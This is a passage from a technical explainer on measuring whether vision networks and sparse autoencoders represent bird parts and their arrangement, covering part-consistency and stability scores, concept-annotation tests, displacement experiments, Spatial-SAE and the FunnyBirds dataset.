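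Training also replaces each prototype with the most similar vector from a training photograph of its species. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as essential for interpreting the prototype. The network can then support a classification by matching a region of a new photograph to a similar region of a training photograph. But no one specifies which body part a prototype should match, just as no one labels the parts of a DPM. Researchers used to support their interpretations with a few example images, which are easy to pick selectively.

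### From a response to two scores

Huang and colleagues check every prototype on all the test photographs of its species:

1. Enlarge the prototype's map of similarities to the size of the photograph and find the highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point.
3. Make a list with a 1 for each labelled part inside the box and a 0 for every other part.
4. Average the lists over all the photographs. The result is the share of photographs in which each part was in the box.
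5. Call the prototype consistent if at least one part has a share of 0.8 or more.
6. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph, make a new list, and check whether it is identical to the old one.

Let $o_j(x)$ be the list for prototype $j$ on photograph $x$, $I_j$ the test photographs of its species, and $M$ the number of prototypes. The part consistency score is

$$S_{con} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_i a_{j,i} \geq 0.8\Big], \qquad a_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} o_j(x),$$

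where $a_{j,i}$ is the share for part $i$. The perturbation stability score, with noise $\xi$, is

$$S_{sta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbf{1}\big[o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\big].$$

Researchers usually report both as percentages. Here is an invented prototype on ten photographs:

| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts after noise | Same list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | yes |
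| 2 | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | yes |
| 3 | beak | beak | yes |
| 4 | beak, throat | beak | no |
| 5 | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | yes |
| 6 | beak | beak | yes |
| 7 | beak, forehead | beak | no |
| 8 | beak, throat | beak, throat | yes |
| 9 | belly | belly | yes |
| 10 | none | none | yes |

The beak is in the box in eight of the ten photographs, so its share is 0.8, just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. The list of parts in the box stays the same in eight photographs, so the prototype also contributes 0.8 to the stability score. The list changes in photographs 4 and 7 only because a neighbouring part drops out, while the beak stays in the box. Photograph 10 counts as a success even though the prototype landed on no labelled part either time. The formula would therefore give a perfect stability score to a prototype that always responds to the same patch of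 sky.

The consistency score also covers only one species at a time. A prototype that responds to anything thin and red would pass on oystercatchers by always finding the beak, and it would never be tested on pigeons. SAE features don't belong to a species, so an analyst who adapts the score to them should average over several species.

### What the networks score

On CUB, with an image network called ResNet152, ProtoPNet scores 28.3 for consistency and 56.7 for stability. The consistency score means that more than 70% of its prototypes don't stay on the same part, even within a single species. Consistency also varies with the underlying network, from 15.1 to 31.6 across the five that Huang and colleagues tried.

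*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) does considerably better, scoring 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability without using part labels in training. It gives each species five channels, which serve as its prototypes. At every location in the image, all the channels compete, so a strong response in one lowers the others. The network then keeps only each channel's highest value.

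| Method | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| Post-hoc prototypes | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Huang and colleagues' own network | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores, but their comparison leaves out the post-hoc prototypes and the network by Huang and colleagues. The rows also don't all use the same underlying network, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gap between ProtoPNet and both the post-hoc prototypes and Huang and colleagues' network is more reliable, because all three have scores for ResNet152.

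The post-hoc result is the most relevant to SAEs because its prototypes come from an ordinary classifier that was already trained. For each species, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* approximates the network's feature vectors as sums of three directions, using only positive amounts of each. It then adjusts the directions so that they add up exactly to the classifier's weights for that species. The predictions stay the same, yet the extracted parts are about twice as consistent as ProtoPNet's. The method can only find parts for which the classifier already has distinct features.

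Classification accuracy is a poor substitute for these scores. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate part-prototype networks were generally also more consistent and stable. But when Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's competition between channels and its selection of the highest value, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

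### Why training with part masks can raise the score

LucidPPN has the highest consistency in the table. It is also the only method there that Carretero and colleagues describe as training with part masks, which outline the region each part covers. The masks come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that divides objects into parts, and LucidPPN uses them to align its prototypes with those parts. Carretero and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of LucidPPN's lead.

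If a mask outlines the head in every training photograph, and training penalises a prototype for responding anywhere else, the box around the prototype's response in test photographs will usually contain the beak or the crown, which is what the score counts. A program produced the masks and people produced the labels, so the test isn't circular. But if both divide a bird in similar ways, a high score partly measures how well the prototypes learned to follow the masks. That is useful to someone who wants dependable explanations from the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that networks trained only on species names represent heads.

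### What the scores can miss

Carmichael and colleagues use both scores but list several weaknesses, one of which is that the box has a fixed size. In the 224 by 224 pixel photographs they use, it covers about a tenth of the area. The box may contain only the beak in a close-up but the whole bird in a distant shot, in which case any response on the bird would count as finding every part.

The box may also be in the wrong place. Enlarging the similarity map assumes that a vector in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph, but in most of the networks that earlier studies used, each vector depends on every pixel. Carmichael and colleagues therefore restrict how much of the image a vector can depend on, and trace each vector back to the exact region that influences it. On the same VGG16-based version of their network, tracing gave a consistency of 69.5 and enlarging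 the map gave 44.1. Tracing gave higher consistency for eight of the ten networks they tested, equal consistency for one, and lower consistency for ResNet50 (47.9 against 53.5). A consistency score therefore depends on both the network and the method used to locate its responses.

To address this problem, Huang and colleagues trained their deep layers to preserve the spatial layout of the early ones. On ResNet34, this raised the similarity between the two layouts from 12.4% to 70.8%, but consistency rose only from 67.5 to 70.6. Either the poor alignment did little harm, or the consistency score is barely sensitive to it.

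The threshold of 0.8 is another arbitrary choice. If a network has ten prototypes that each find their part in 78% of photographs, its consistency score is 0. A network with three prototypes that succeed in 90% of photographs and seven that succeed in 20% scores 30. Carmichael and colleagues propose averaging the shares without a threshold, which would give these networks 78 and 41. Most of the averages they computed were between 60 and 80, so many prototypes may fall just short of the threshold. Chance also affects the score when there are few photographs. With ten photographs, a prototype that finds the beak 70% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of passing.

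CUB labels left and right wings separately, so a prototype that always finds the wing nearer the camera could have a share of about 0.5 for each wing and fail the test. The formula also lowers a part's share when a photograph doesn't show that part. Carmichael and colleagues merge left and right and ignore hidden parts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those they cite from Huang and colleagues.

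CUB also has no labels for anything except birds, although prototypes are known to respond to branches, the sea and people's hands. A prototype for branches would often have a perching bird's legs in its box, so it could pass as a consistent and stable leg detector without responding to legs. Artificial datasets such as FunnyBirds avoid missing labels because their makers know where every part is, but they still have the other problems.

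### Vision SAEs against concept labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). They trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. The labels were the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 312 bird attributes in CUB, such as "striped breast". The SAEs received only one vector per photograph, so the test can show whether a feature is active on birds with striped breasts, but not whether the breast is the part it responds to.

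To match features with attributes, Klotz and colleagues record only whether each feature is active. They use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the feature's active photographs that have the attribute) and recall $R$ (the share of photographs with the attribute on which the feature is active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, the evaluation also includes groups of up to three features, where a group is active if any member is. Suppose ten photographs show a yellow beak. One feature is active on five of them and nowhere else, so its F1 is 0.67. Another is active on four of the remaining five and on one bird with a black beak. Together they are active on ten photographs, nine of them correctly, so their F1 is 0.9. In the experiments, groups matched the labels better than single features did. But on CUB with CLIP,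 the groups still scored well below classifiers trained directly on the labels, so the network's vectors contain information about these attributes that the SAEs did not isolate.

A match may still rest on something that merely accompanies the attribute. One SAE's best match for "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to produce pairs of photographs that differ in a single attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, in which a solid breast might become spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears. If a group of features switches on after an edit, it scores 1. If it switches off, it scores −1, and if nothing changes, 0. Averaged over all pairs, the result is

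$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem},$$

where $\Delta_{add}$ is for the groups that match the added attribute and $\Delta_{rem}$ for those that match the removed one. A perfect set of features would score 2 on the birds and 1 on the scenes, where nothing is added.

The score dropped to nearly zero for an SAE with random weights and for random activations, and the matching scores also fell clearly. Some established measures failed this check. One that compares the images that most activate a feature hardly changed, and a measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

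Better matching did not always bring a better response to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP and CUB, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. In their DINOv2 results, however, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries, responded best on the bird pairs at the largest sizes.

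Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups of features matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone. These groups switched on or off in 21% of cases on the birds and 12% on the scenes. The researchers call this low, but 21% is a lot for anyone who wants to rely on a single feature. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits, since annotators rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

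One failure closely resembles the detector of thin, red things. The features that best matched "orange upperparts" were most active on orange birds, but in three of the four top photographs the orange was on the underside. The features had apparently captured the colour but not its place on the body. In another case, the features correctly detected striped breasts and the human labels were wrong.

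### What early studies found, and whose parts they looked for

Researchers compared network units with part labels before SAEs existed. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, turned the filters of AlexNet, an early image network, into part detectors. For each part, they trained a program to shift and resize a filter's region to fit the labelled boxes, and used a search algorithm to choose the best combination of filters. Even with this help, only 34 of 105 labelled parts emerged, mostly large or distinctive ones such as heads and wheels.

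Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also showed people the ten images that activated each filter most strongly, for each class of object, and asked whether the highlighted regions had anything in common. On average, 7% of filters matched a part and about 10% matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most matched nothing people could identify. But among the roughly nine filters per class that contributed most to recognising the object, 40% matched a part. They suggest that this overlap may be why earlier researchers, who looked at a few filters by eye, had the impression that parts were common.

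*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to objects, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and tested whether random combinations of units match human concepts as well as individual units do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer follow-up, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of arbitrary axes for the same space.

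Later work has mostly kept the basic idea but changed which features are tested and how. SAEs produce directions that need not match any single unit, though researchers were already looking at combinations of filters by 2016. Tests now use noise and edited photographs to measure how a feature responds to a change, whereas early studies mainly recorded what it responded to. The figures for AlexNet also can't be applied to CLIP or DINOv2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that more parts emerge in deeper layers, and fewer when a network learns to recognise scenes.

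A low consistency score does not necessarily mean that a feature is unstable, because the feature may consistently cover a region that has no part label. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that most of the filters that contributed most to recognising an object did not match any part that people could name. Similarly, detection with part models became much worse when Azizpour and Laptev fixed the parts at their labelled positions during training. A network that recognises birds might have a feature that always covers the lower half of the beak and the throat, a region with no label of its own in CUB. When a feature fails the consistency test, an analyst can show people the image regions where it responds most strongly and ask what they have in common, without giving them a list of parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found additional parts this way, including some that the dataset had no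 labels for.

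## Testing whether the arrangement of parts is represented

A network may have one feature that always marks beaks and another that always marks feet without representing where the beak is relative to the feet. In a pictorial structure, the springs specify these relations, but an SAE's dictionary is a list of directions with nothing to connect "beak" to "feet".

An analyst can measure the spatial relation between two features by finding where each is most active in many photographs, then computing the average and spread of the offset between those locations. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher computed their springs from labelled points in much the same way. But a small spread may only show that birds' beaks and feet lie in predictable places. To learn whether the network's output depends on the offset, the analyst has to change the offset and check whether the output changes.

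### Moving one part at a time

Suppose a network recognises a bird in a photograph, and annotators have outlined the beak. The analyst cuts out the beak, fills the hole, pastes the beak back at increasing distances from its original place, and records the network's response each time. The response can be the score for the species or the activation of a feature. A probability is less suitable because it hardly changes near 0 or 1.

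If the network treats the beak like a part on a spring, moving the beak $d$ cells should lower the response by $k d^2$, where $k$ is the stiffness, until the response levels off. For the DPM part worked through earlier, the drops were 0.05 after one cell, 0.20 after two and 0.40 from three cells on. Dividing each drop by the squared distance gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.044, so the ratio is constant until the curve levels off. If the response fell by a steady 0.10 per cell, the ratios would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.033. A network that responds only to the beak's presence would respond equally at every distance.

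A good quadratic fit at short distances is weak evidence for a spring, because almost any smooth curve looks quadratic close to its peak. Comparing parts is more informative. In a pictorial structure with Gaussian springs, stiffness is inversely proportional to the variance of a part's position. If the standard deviation of the tail's position is twice that of the beak's, the beak's curve should be four times as steep.

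Moving two parts together can show whether the network represents their positions relative to each other. In a DPM, every spring connects a part to the root, so the drop in score from moving the beak and the eye together is the sum of the drops from moving each alone. If a spring also connected the beak to the eye, it would not stretch when both moved the same way, and the combined drop would be smaller than that sum. A smaller combined drop in a trained network would be evidence that it represents this relation, but not proof, because the network may combine evidence nonlinearly in other ways.

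### What can distort the curve

Moving a beak within a photograph leaves seams where it is pasted and may leave a smudge where the hole is filled. The analyst can estimate the effect of these artifacts by cutting out the beak and pasting it back in the same place, and by moving a piece of background of the same size. Another control is to move the whole bird, which changes the beak's position in the photograph but not its position on the bird. Rendered birds, such as those in FunnyBirds, leave no hole to fill.

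The patch grid can also produce bumps in the curve. DINOv2's patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so a shift of seven pixels changes how the beak is split between patches. Shifts in multiples of 14 pixels avoid this.

Activations near the moved part may change even where the pixels don't. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) compared identical background patches in different surroundings. In versions of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch, activations for background within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8–20% more than those for distant background. The difference was largest in the middle layers and shrank towards the output. A change in activations next to a moved beak may therefore reflect general mixing between patches rather than a relation between particular parts.

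The hardest problem is that a bird with its beak on its back doesn't resemble anything in the training data. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers took 400 regions of photographs in which people see a face in an object, such as an electrical outlet, and asked several models to label each region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They then cut each region into 8 by 8 tiles and shuffled them. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, chose "human" for 59% of the intact regions and 25% of the shuffled ones. We would expect this drop if its answer depended on the arrangement.

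One version of CLIP did the opposite, labeling 19% of the intact regions and 86% of the shuffled ones "human". When Chen and colleagues described each category with four texts, including concrete descriptions of things that are not faces, those figures changed to 36% and 22%. The image encoder and the images were the same in both tests. The first result probably occurred because none of the original descriptions fit a jumble of tiles. A model's response to a scrambled image can therefore depend as much on the available answers as on the arrangement of the parts.

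### From bags of features to visual anagrams

Early evidence suggested that networks could do well without using arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that classifies an image from small local features and ignores where they are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of images. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge suggested that deep networks had improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that a network uses arrangement, though a network that can use arrangement may still do so.

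In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested whether networks represent the arrangement of parts by using "Frankenstein" silhouettes, in which one half of an animal is mirrored and rejoined to the other. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, people recognised these much less well than unaltered silhouettes, while networks did about equally well on both. The test is limited because mirroring half of a symmetric shape changes nothing and silhouettes leave out internal detail.

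Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found a way to rearrange an image without making it meaningless. They used an image generator to produce 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. These are some of the scores, in percent:

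| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |

SigLIP and the supervised vision transformer (ViT) have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognises three times as many anagram pairs. The scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test has 72 pairs. With so few pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between SigLIP and the supervised ViT is far larger.

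Rearranging the pieces also changes what meets at their edges, and a network could use these local junctions. Doshi and colleagues argue against this because BagNets, which process only small areas of an image, score close to chance. The control is not conclusive, because the pictures look like paintings rather than photographs, which might also make BagNets fail.

Their experiments on attention, which passes information between a transformer's patches, are stronger evidence. When they let each patch in DINOv2 attend only to patches one or two steps away, the anagram score collapsed, especially when they restricted the middle layers. When they allowed only more distant connections, the score hardly changed.

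The choice of layer also matters when extracting features. In early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring network, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In late layers this was reversed. In a ResNet-50, which recognised 16.7% of the pairs, shared pieces affected similarity more than shared category did in every layer.

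Anagrams show that some networks depend on the arrangement of image pieces, but the pieces are squares rather than real parts such as beaks or feet. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* reports a similar test on 3-D shapes, in which labelled parts, such as an aeroplane's wings and tail, were moved to random places. Neither test measures how the response changes with how far a piece or part is moved, so neither can show that a network uses anything like a quadratic spring.

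### Layout without texture

Another approach removes the appearance of the parts and keeps their layout. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares two bird classifiers that divide each image into parts and score a species by adding up one term per part. In the isolated classifier, each term depends only on the pixels of its own part, while in the full-attention classifier, every patch can attend to all the others. The test replaces every pixel of every part with the mean colour, leaving only the parts' shapes and positions. On 2,000 test images from CUB, the isolated classifier then identified the species correctly in 0.7% of images, against 0.5% by chance, and the full-attention classifier did so in 37.5%.

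A transformer can extract a good deal of information from the shapes and layout of parts. The test doesn't separate shape from layout, and a distinctive wing outline could help even if the wing's position did not.

The researchers also replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of the runner-up species. In the isolated classifier, the new part's term favoured the donor's species in 64.7% of cases. With full attention, it favoured the donor's species in 11.3% of cases and the original species in 86.3%. The term for a beak in an ordinary transformer may therefore depend mostly on the rest of the bird. A displacement test should measure the network's output as well as the activations at the beak.

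In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) kept an object's outline and some internal edges but replaced its texture. DINOv2 recognised 92.8% of the original photographs and 55.4% of the same objects drawn as black shapes on grey. When the shapes were openings in a fogged mirror with an unrelated scene behind them, it recognised 6.1%. Correct shapes still gave more evidence for the right category than scrambled shapes did.

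The drop to 6.1% is not evidence that DINOv2 lost the shapes. Much of it occurred when the researchers added fog, before they added the unrelated scene. A new linear classifier trained on DINOv2's activations for the mirror images chose the correct category out of 100 in 36.35% of cases. However, Vadaei and colleagues caution that the information the classifier used may not be purely geometric. Their scrambled shapes have the same area as the originals, but only approximately match their other geometric properties.

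A model that depends on how an object's parts are arranged may not depend on how whole objects are arranged. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on DINOv3's activations recognises objects less often when they are not in their usual arrangement (a rider above a horse, for example). It found that arrangement had no measurable effect beyond that of whether the two objects usually occur together. But the images were generated without regard to the usual arrangement, and the researchers did not compare the same pair of objects in usual and unusual arrangements.

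### Changing positions inside the network

Researchers can avoid seams and holes by changing the network's internal record of position instead of the image. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, did this for four vision transformers with absolute position embeddings, which add a learned vector for each patch's place in the grid at the start. They trained SAEs on an early layer and found that about 20 of the 3,840 features mark particular rows or columns. In one network, a linear classifier could recover a patch's exact position with 99.7% accuracy. Setting these features to zero reduced that to 22.9%, while setting the same number of random features to zero reduced it only to 99.1%.

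Moving the activations of the position features between patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points, more than matched controls did. These networks therefore use position when they classify images. But to represent a relation such as "beak above feet", later layers would have to combine position features, such as one for "third row", with content. The experiment does not show that they do. The altered activations may also be as unfamiliar to the later layers as a scrambled photograph is to the whole network.

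Mannes and colleagues found no position features in networks with rotary position embeddings, such as DINOv3. These networks compute relative positions within attention at every layer, and classification depends on that mechanism too. So an SAE dictionary without position features is not evidence that the network ignores arrangement.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) ran a similar test on LLaVA 1.5, shuffling the image vectors between the image encoder and the language model. It found only minor drops on standard benchmarks and concluded that such models tend to treat an image as a bag of tokens. But the shuffle may not have removed all the information about position, because each vector may still contain its original row and column, as in the networks that Mannes and colleagues studied. The benchmarks also seem to need little spatial detail, since compressing the whole image into a single vector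 caused only minor losses on three of them.

### Why the ordinary SAE loss ignores arrangement

Even when a network represents arrangement, the ordinary SAE loss gives no credit for preserving it, because the loss stays the same when patches are shuffled together with their codes. Mencattini and colleagues state this as an equation. Let each row of $H$ be the activation vector of one patch, let the same row of $Z$ be its sparse code, and let $D$ be the dictionary. If a matrix $P$ puts the rows in a different order, then

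$$\mathcal{L}(PZ, D; PH) = \mathcal{L}(Z, D; H).$$

The same fact has a probabilistic form. Like a spring's cost, an SAE's sparsity penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, in this case a prior over codes. Because the penalty is a separate sum over patches, the prior is a product,

$$p(Z) = \prod_i p(z_i),$$

which means that the codes of different patches are independent. If "wing" is active in one patch, the prior makes it no more likely in the next.

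Ordinary SAE features still have some spatial structure, because neighbouring patches of a wing often have similar activations and the encoder gives similar codes to similar activations. Mencattini and colleagues confirmed that a patch's neighbours in DINOv2 predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. But when two dictionaries reconstruct the patches equally well with equally sparse codes, the loss does not favour the one whose features cover whole regions.

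### A penalty on neighbouring codes

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ is for content that continues across patches, such as a wing or a lawn. The "innovation" part $r_i$ is for local departures, such as a thin pole in front of a wall. Training adds the penalty

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left[\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\|s_i - s_j\|^2 + \kappa\sum_i \|r_i\|^2 - \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\|r_i - r_j\|^2\right],$$

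where the pairs $(i,j)$ are neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a pair and $\mu$ sets the overall strength. The first sum charges for differences between neighbouring smooth codes. The last one rewards differences between neighbouring innovation codes, and the constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep the innovation terms from becoming negative.

Suppose four patches lie in a row, only adjacent patches are neighbours, and all weights are 1. If a smooth "wing" feature has strengths 2, 2, 0, 0, the squared differences between neighbours are 0, 4 and 0, for a total of 4. If the strengths are 2, 0, 2, 0, the total is 12. An ordinary sparsity penalty is the same for both patterns. The innovation part penalizes the connected pattern more than the alternating one. With $\kappa$ about 3.41, the penalties are 23.3 and 15.3 respectively, before multiplication by $\mu/2$.

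The smooth penalty looks much like a spring, since both charge for the square of a difference between two things. The difference lies in what can move. With a spring, the variables are the positions of parts, and the cost is, for instance,

$$k\,(x_{\text{beak}} - x_{\text{feet}} - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is the usual offset. In Spatial-SAE, the patches stay where they are, and the variables are the strengths of features in them. Shifting a whole wing region three patches to the right moves all its squared differences along with it, so the penalty stays the same as long as the region doesn't reach the edge of the image. A spring between the wing and the head would charge for the full displacement.

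The penalty also compares each feature only with itself. The squared distance between two codes is a sum over features, with one term for "beak" and another for "feet" but none that combines them. The penalty can therefore encourage connected beaks and connected feet, but it does not constrain where the beak lies relative to the feet. The encoder might learn some local layouts, because it predicts the smooth code using the positions of patches up to two steps away.

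### How closely the synthetic data fit the method

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial activations with a known dictionary. They placed 256 feature directions in a 32-dimensional space and generated images of 16 by 16 patches with 60 combinations of spatial settings. Five seeds per combination gave 300 matched comparisons for each type of SAE. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE outperformed an ordinary SAE. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets its limit on active features across a whole batch of patches.

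| SAE type | Recovery of the true directions | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

The paper reports an improvement in 288 of 300 "settings", which matches the 96% average of the recovery column. That average covers four types of SAE, and the 300 are runs covering 60 distinct settings.

The data do not come directly from the prior that Spatial-SAE assumes, and Mencattini and colleagues regard this as a test of whether the method tolerates a mismatch. But the two are closely related. To create a smooth feature, the generator starts from random noise $\psi$ and computes $(I + \tau L)^{-1}\psi$, where $L$ is the matrix that encodes which patches are neighbours. This is exactly the pattern $x$ that minimises

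$$\|x - \psi\|^2 + \tau \sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

so the generator smooths its data with the same kind of pairwise penalty that Spatial-SAE uses. It then sets negative and low values to zero, which does depart from the assumed prior. For the innovation features, it fills alternating squares, as on a chessboard, and the innovation penalty favours precisely this kind of contrast.

Spatial-SAE also has more information in this comparison because it receives the true smooth and innovation parts of the data separately, while the ordinary SAE receives only their sum. To measure the effect, Mencattini and colleagues trained a version with the separate parts but no spatial penalty. With TopK, this version recovered the directions better than the ordinary SAE in 99% of 159 settings. Adding the penalty improved recovery further in 96% of settings at low strength, 83% at medium and 64% at high.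 The penalty therefore helps, but most of the wins over the ordinary SAE do not depend on it.

In 20% of the settings tested, which varied in sparsity, number of dimensions and size of the learned dictionary, the strongest penalty gave a worse match between learned and true activations than the ordinary SAE. All the tests kept some spatial coherence, with $\tau$ between 4 and 64. None used $\tau = 0$, where active patches would be no more likely to lie next to each other than anywhere else.

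A shuffled control would fill this gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) uses a similar control for a different method, applying one fixed shuffle to the pixel positions of every training image. This preserves the pixel values but destroys the spatial structure. For Spatial-SAE, the patches could be shuffled in the same way while the list of neighbours stays unchanged. Any advantage that remained could not come from the arrangement of the patches.

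### What DINOv2 adds

On real activations, the smooth and innovation parts aren't known in advance, so Spatial-SAE's encoder has to estimate them. It predicts a patch's smooth code from up to 12 nearby patches, without using the patch itself, and then encodes what remains. Mencattini and colleagues trained Spatial-SAE with 3,072 features, 16 of them active per patch. They used DINOv2 activations for photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined objects and regions such as grass and ceilings.

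For each labelled class, they found the feature whose active patches matched the outlines best. They then divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained directly on the labels. They included only classes that this classifier could detect reliably. A score of 100 means that one feature does as well as the classifier.

| SAE type | Match with labels, ordinary | Match with labels, Spatial-SAE | Explained variance, ordinary | Explained variance, Spatial-SAE |
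|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 0.704 | 0.524 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 0.692 | 0.524 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 0.537 | 0.391 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 0.522 | 0.414 |

The match with human labels improved for every type, but explained variance fell by 0.11 to 0.18. The loss was greatest for patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. The ordinary SAE's advantage was 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and 0.37 for the finest. The loss on fine patterns matters for part features because a beak, for example, may cover only one or two patches.

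Spatial-SAE's advantage over an ordinary TopK SAE shrinks when both reconstruct equally well. The TopK SAE explains 0.611 of the variance with eight active features and scores 58.0 on the labels. Spatial-SAE needs 64 active features to explain the same share of the variance, and scores 61.0.

Mencattini and colleagues trained a simpler version, with and without the penalty, whose encoder receives only the patch it is encoding. These experiments isolate the penalty better than the main synthetic comparison does. A weak penalty improved the match with labels in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 6.5 points, and lowered explained variance by a median of 0.055. Making the penalty ten times stronger improved the match by another 6.8 points but lowered explained variance by a further 0.26.

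Another measure, region coherence, compares patches from the same labelled region with equally distant patches from different regions. For TopK it rose from 15.5 to 25.9, but the measure is less independent of the method because the penalty directly encourages similar codes in neighbouring patches. With the strongest penalty, coherence rose another 16 points while the match with labels fell by 43, so high coherence alone is poor evidence that features represent recognisable things.

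The researchers chose their settings on ADE20K and used them unchanged on COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and backgrounds. The match with labels improved for all four types, by 1.4 to 7.1 points, so the gain does not come only from tuning to one dataset. A language model that did not know which method produced each feature also rated Spatial-SAE's activation maps higher on both datasets.

None of these measures tests where one part is relative to another, and Mencattini and colleagues did not change the features to see how DINOv2's output responds. Spatial-SAE could still make a displacement test easier, because a feature that covers a whole wing without holes has a clearer centre. The analyst can then more easily measure its offset from the head before moving either one.

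## Building test cases with a known answer

Mencattini and colleagues knew the true directions in their artificial patches, but on DINOv2 they had only human labels for comparison. Anyone who needs a known answer has to make the images, the activations or the network. The known answer is then the parts in each rendered image and their positions, the directions used to generate the activations, or the written algorithm from which the network was built.

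### Rendered birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of cartoon-like 3-D birds, to test methods that explain image classifiers. Their program starts with a plain body and attaches one each from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. That gives 2,592 combinations, of which they picked 50 at random as "species". The program then varies the viewpoint and lighting and adds background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

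The program can also render the same scene without the beak. The importance of a part is the drop in the network's score for the correct species when that part is missing. If the network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would be unlike any of its training images, so Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images. For an incomplete bird, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct. The results therefore apply to networks trained to handle missing parts, which may rely on more parts than an ordinary classifier does.

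An explanation method might produce a heat map, a set of matching prototypes or a list of important regions. To compare them, Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into an importance for each part and a list of the parts it marks as important. They then compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness combines several checks. If the program deletes every part that the explanation marks as unimportant, the prediction should stay the same. If it deletes the important ones instead, the prediction should change. The marked parts should also be enough to identify the species, and the explanation should not mark parts or background objects that have almost no effect.
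- Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with their measured importance.
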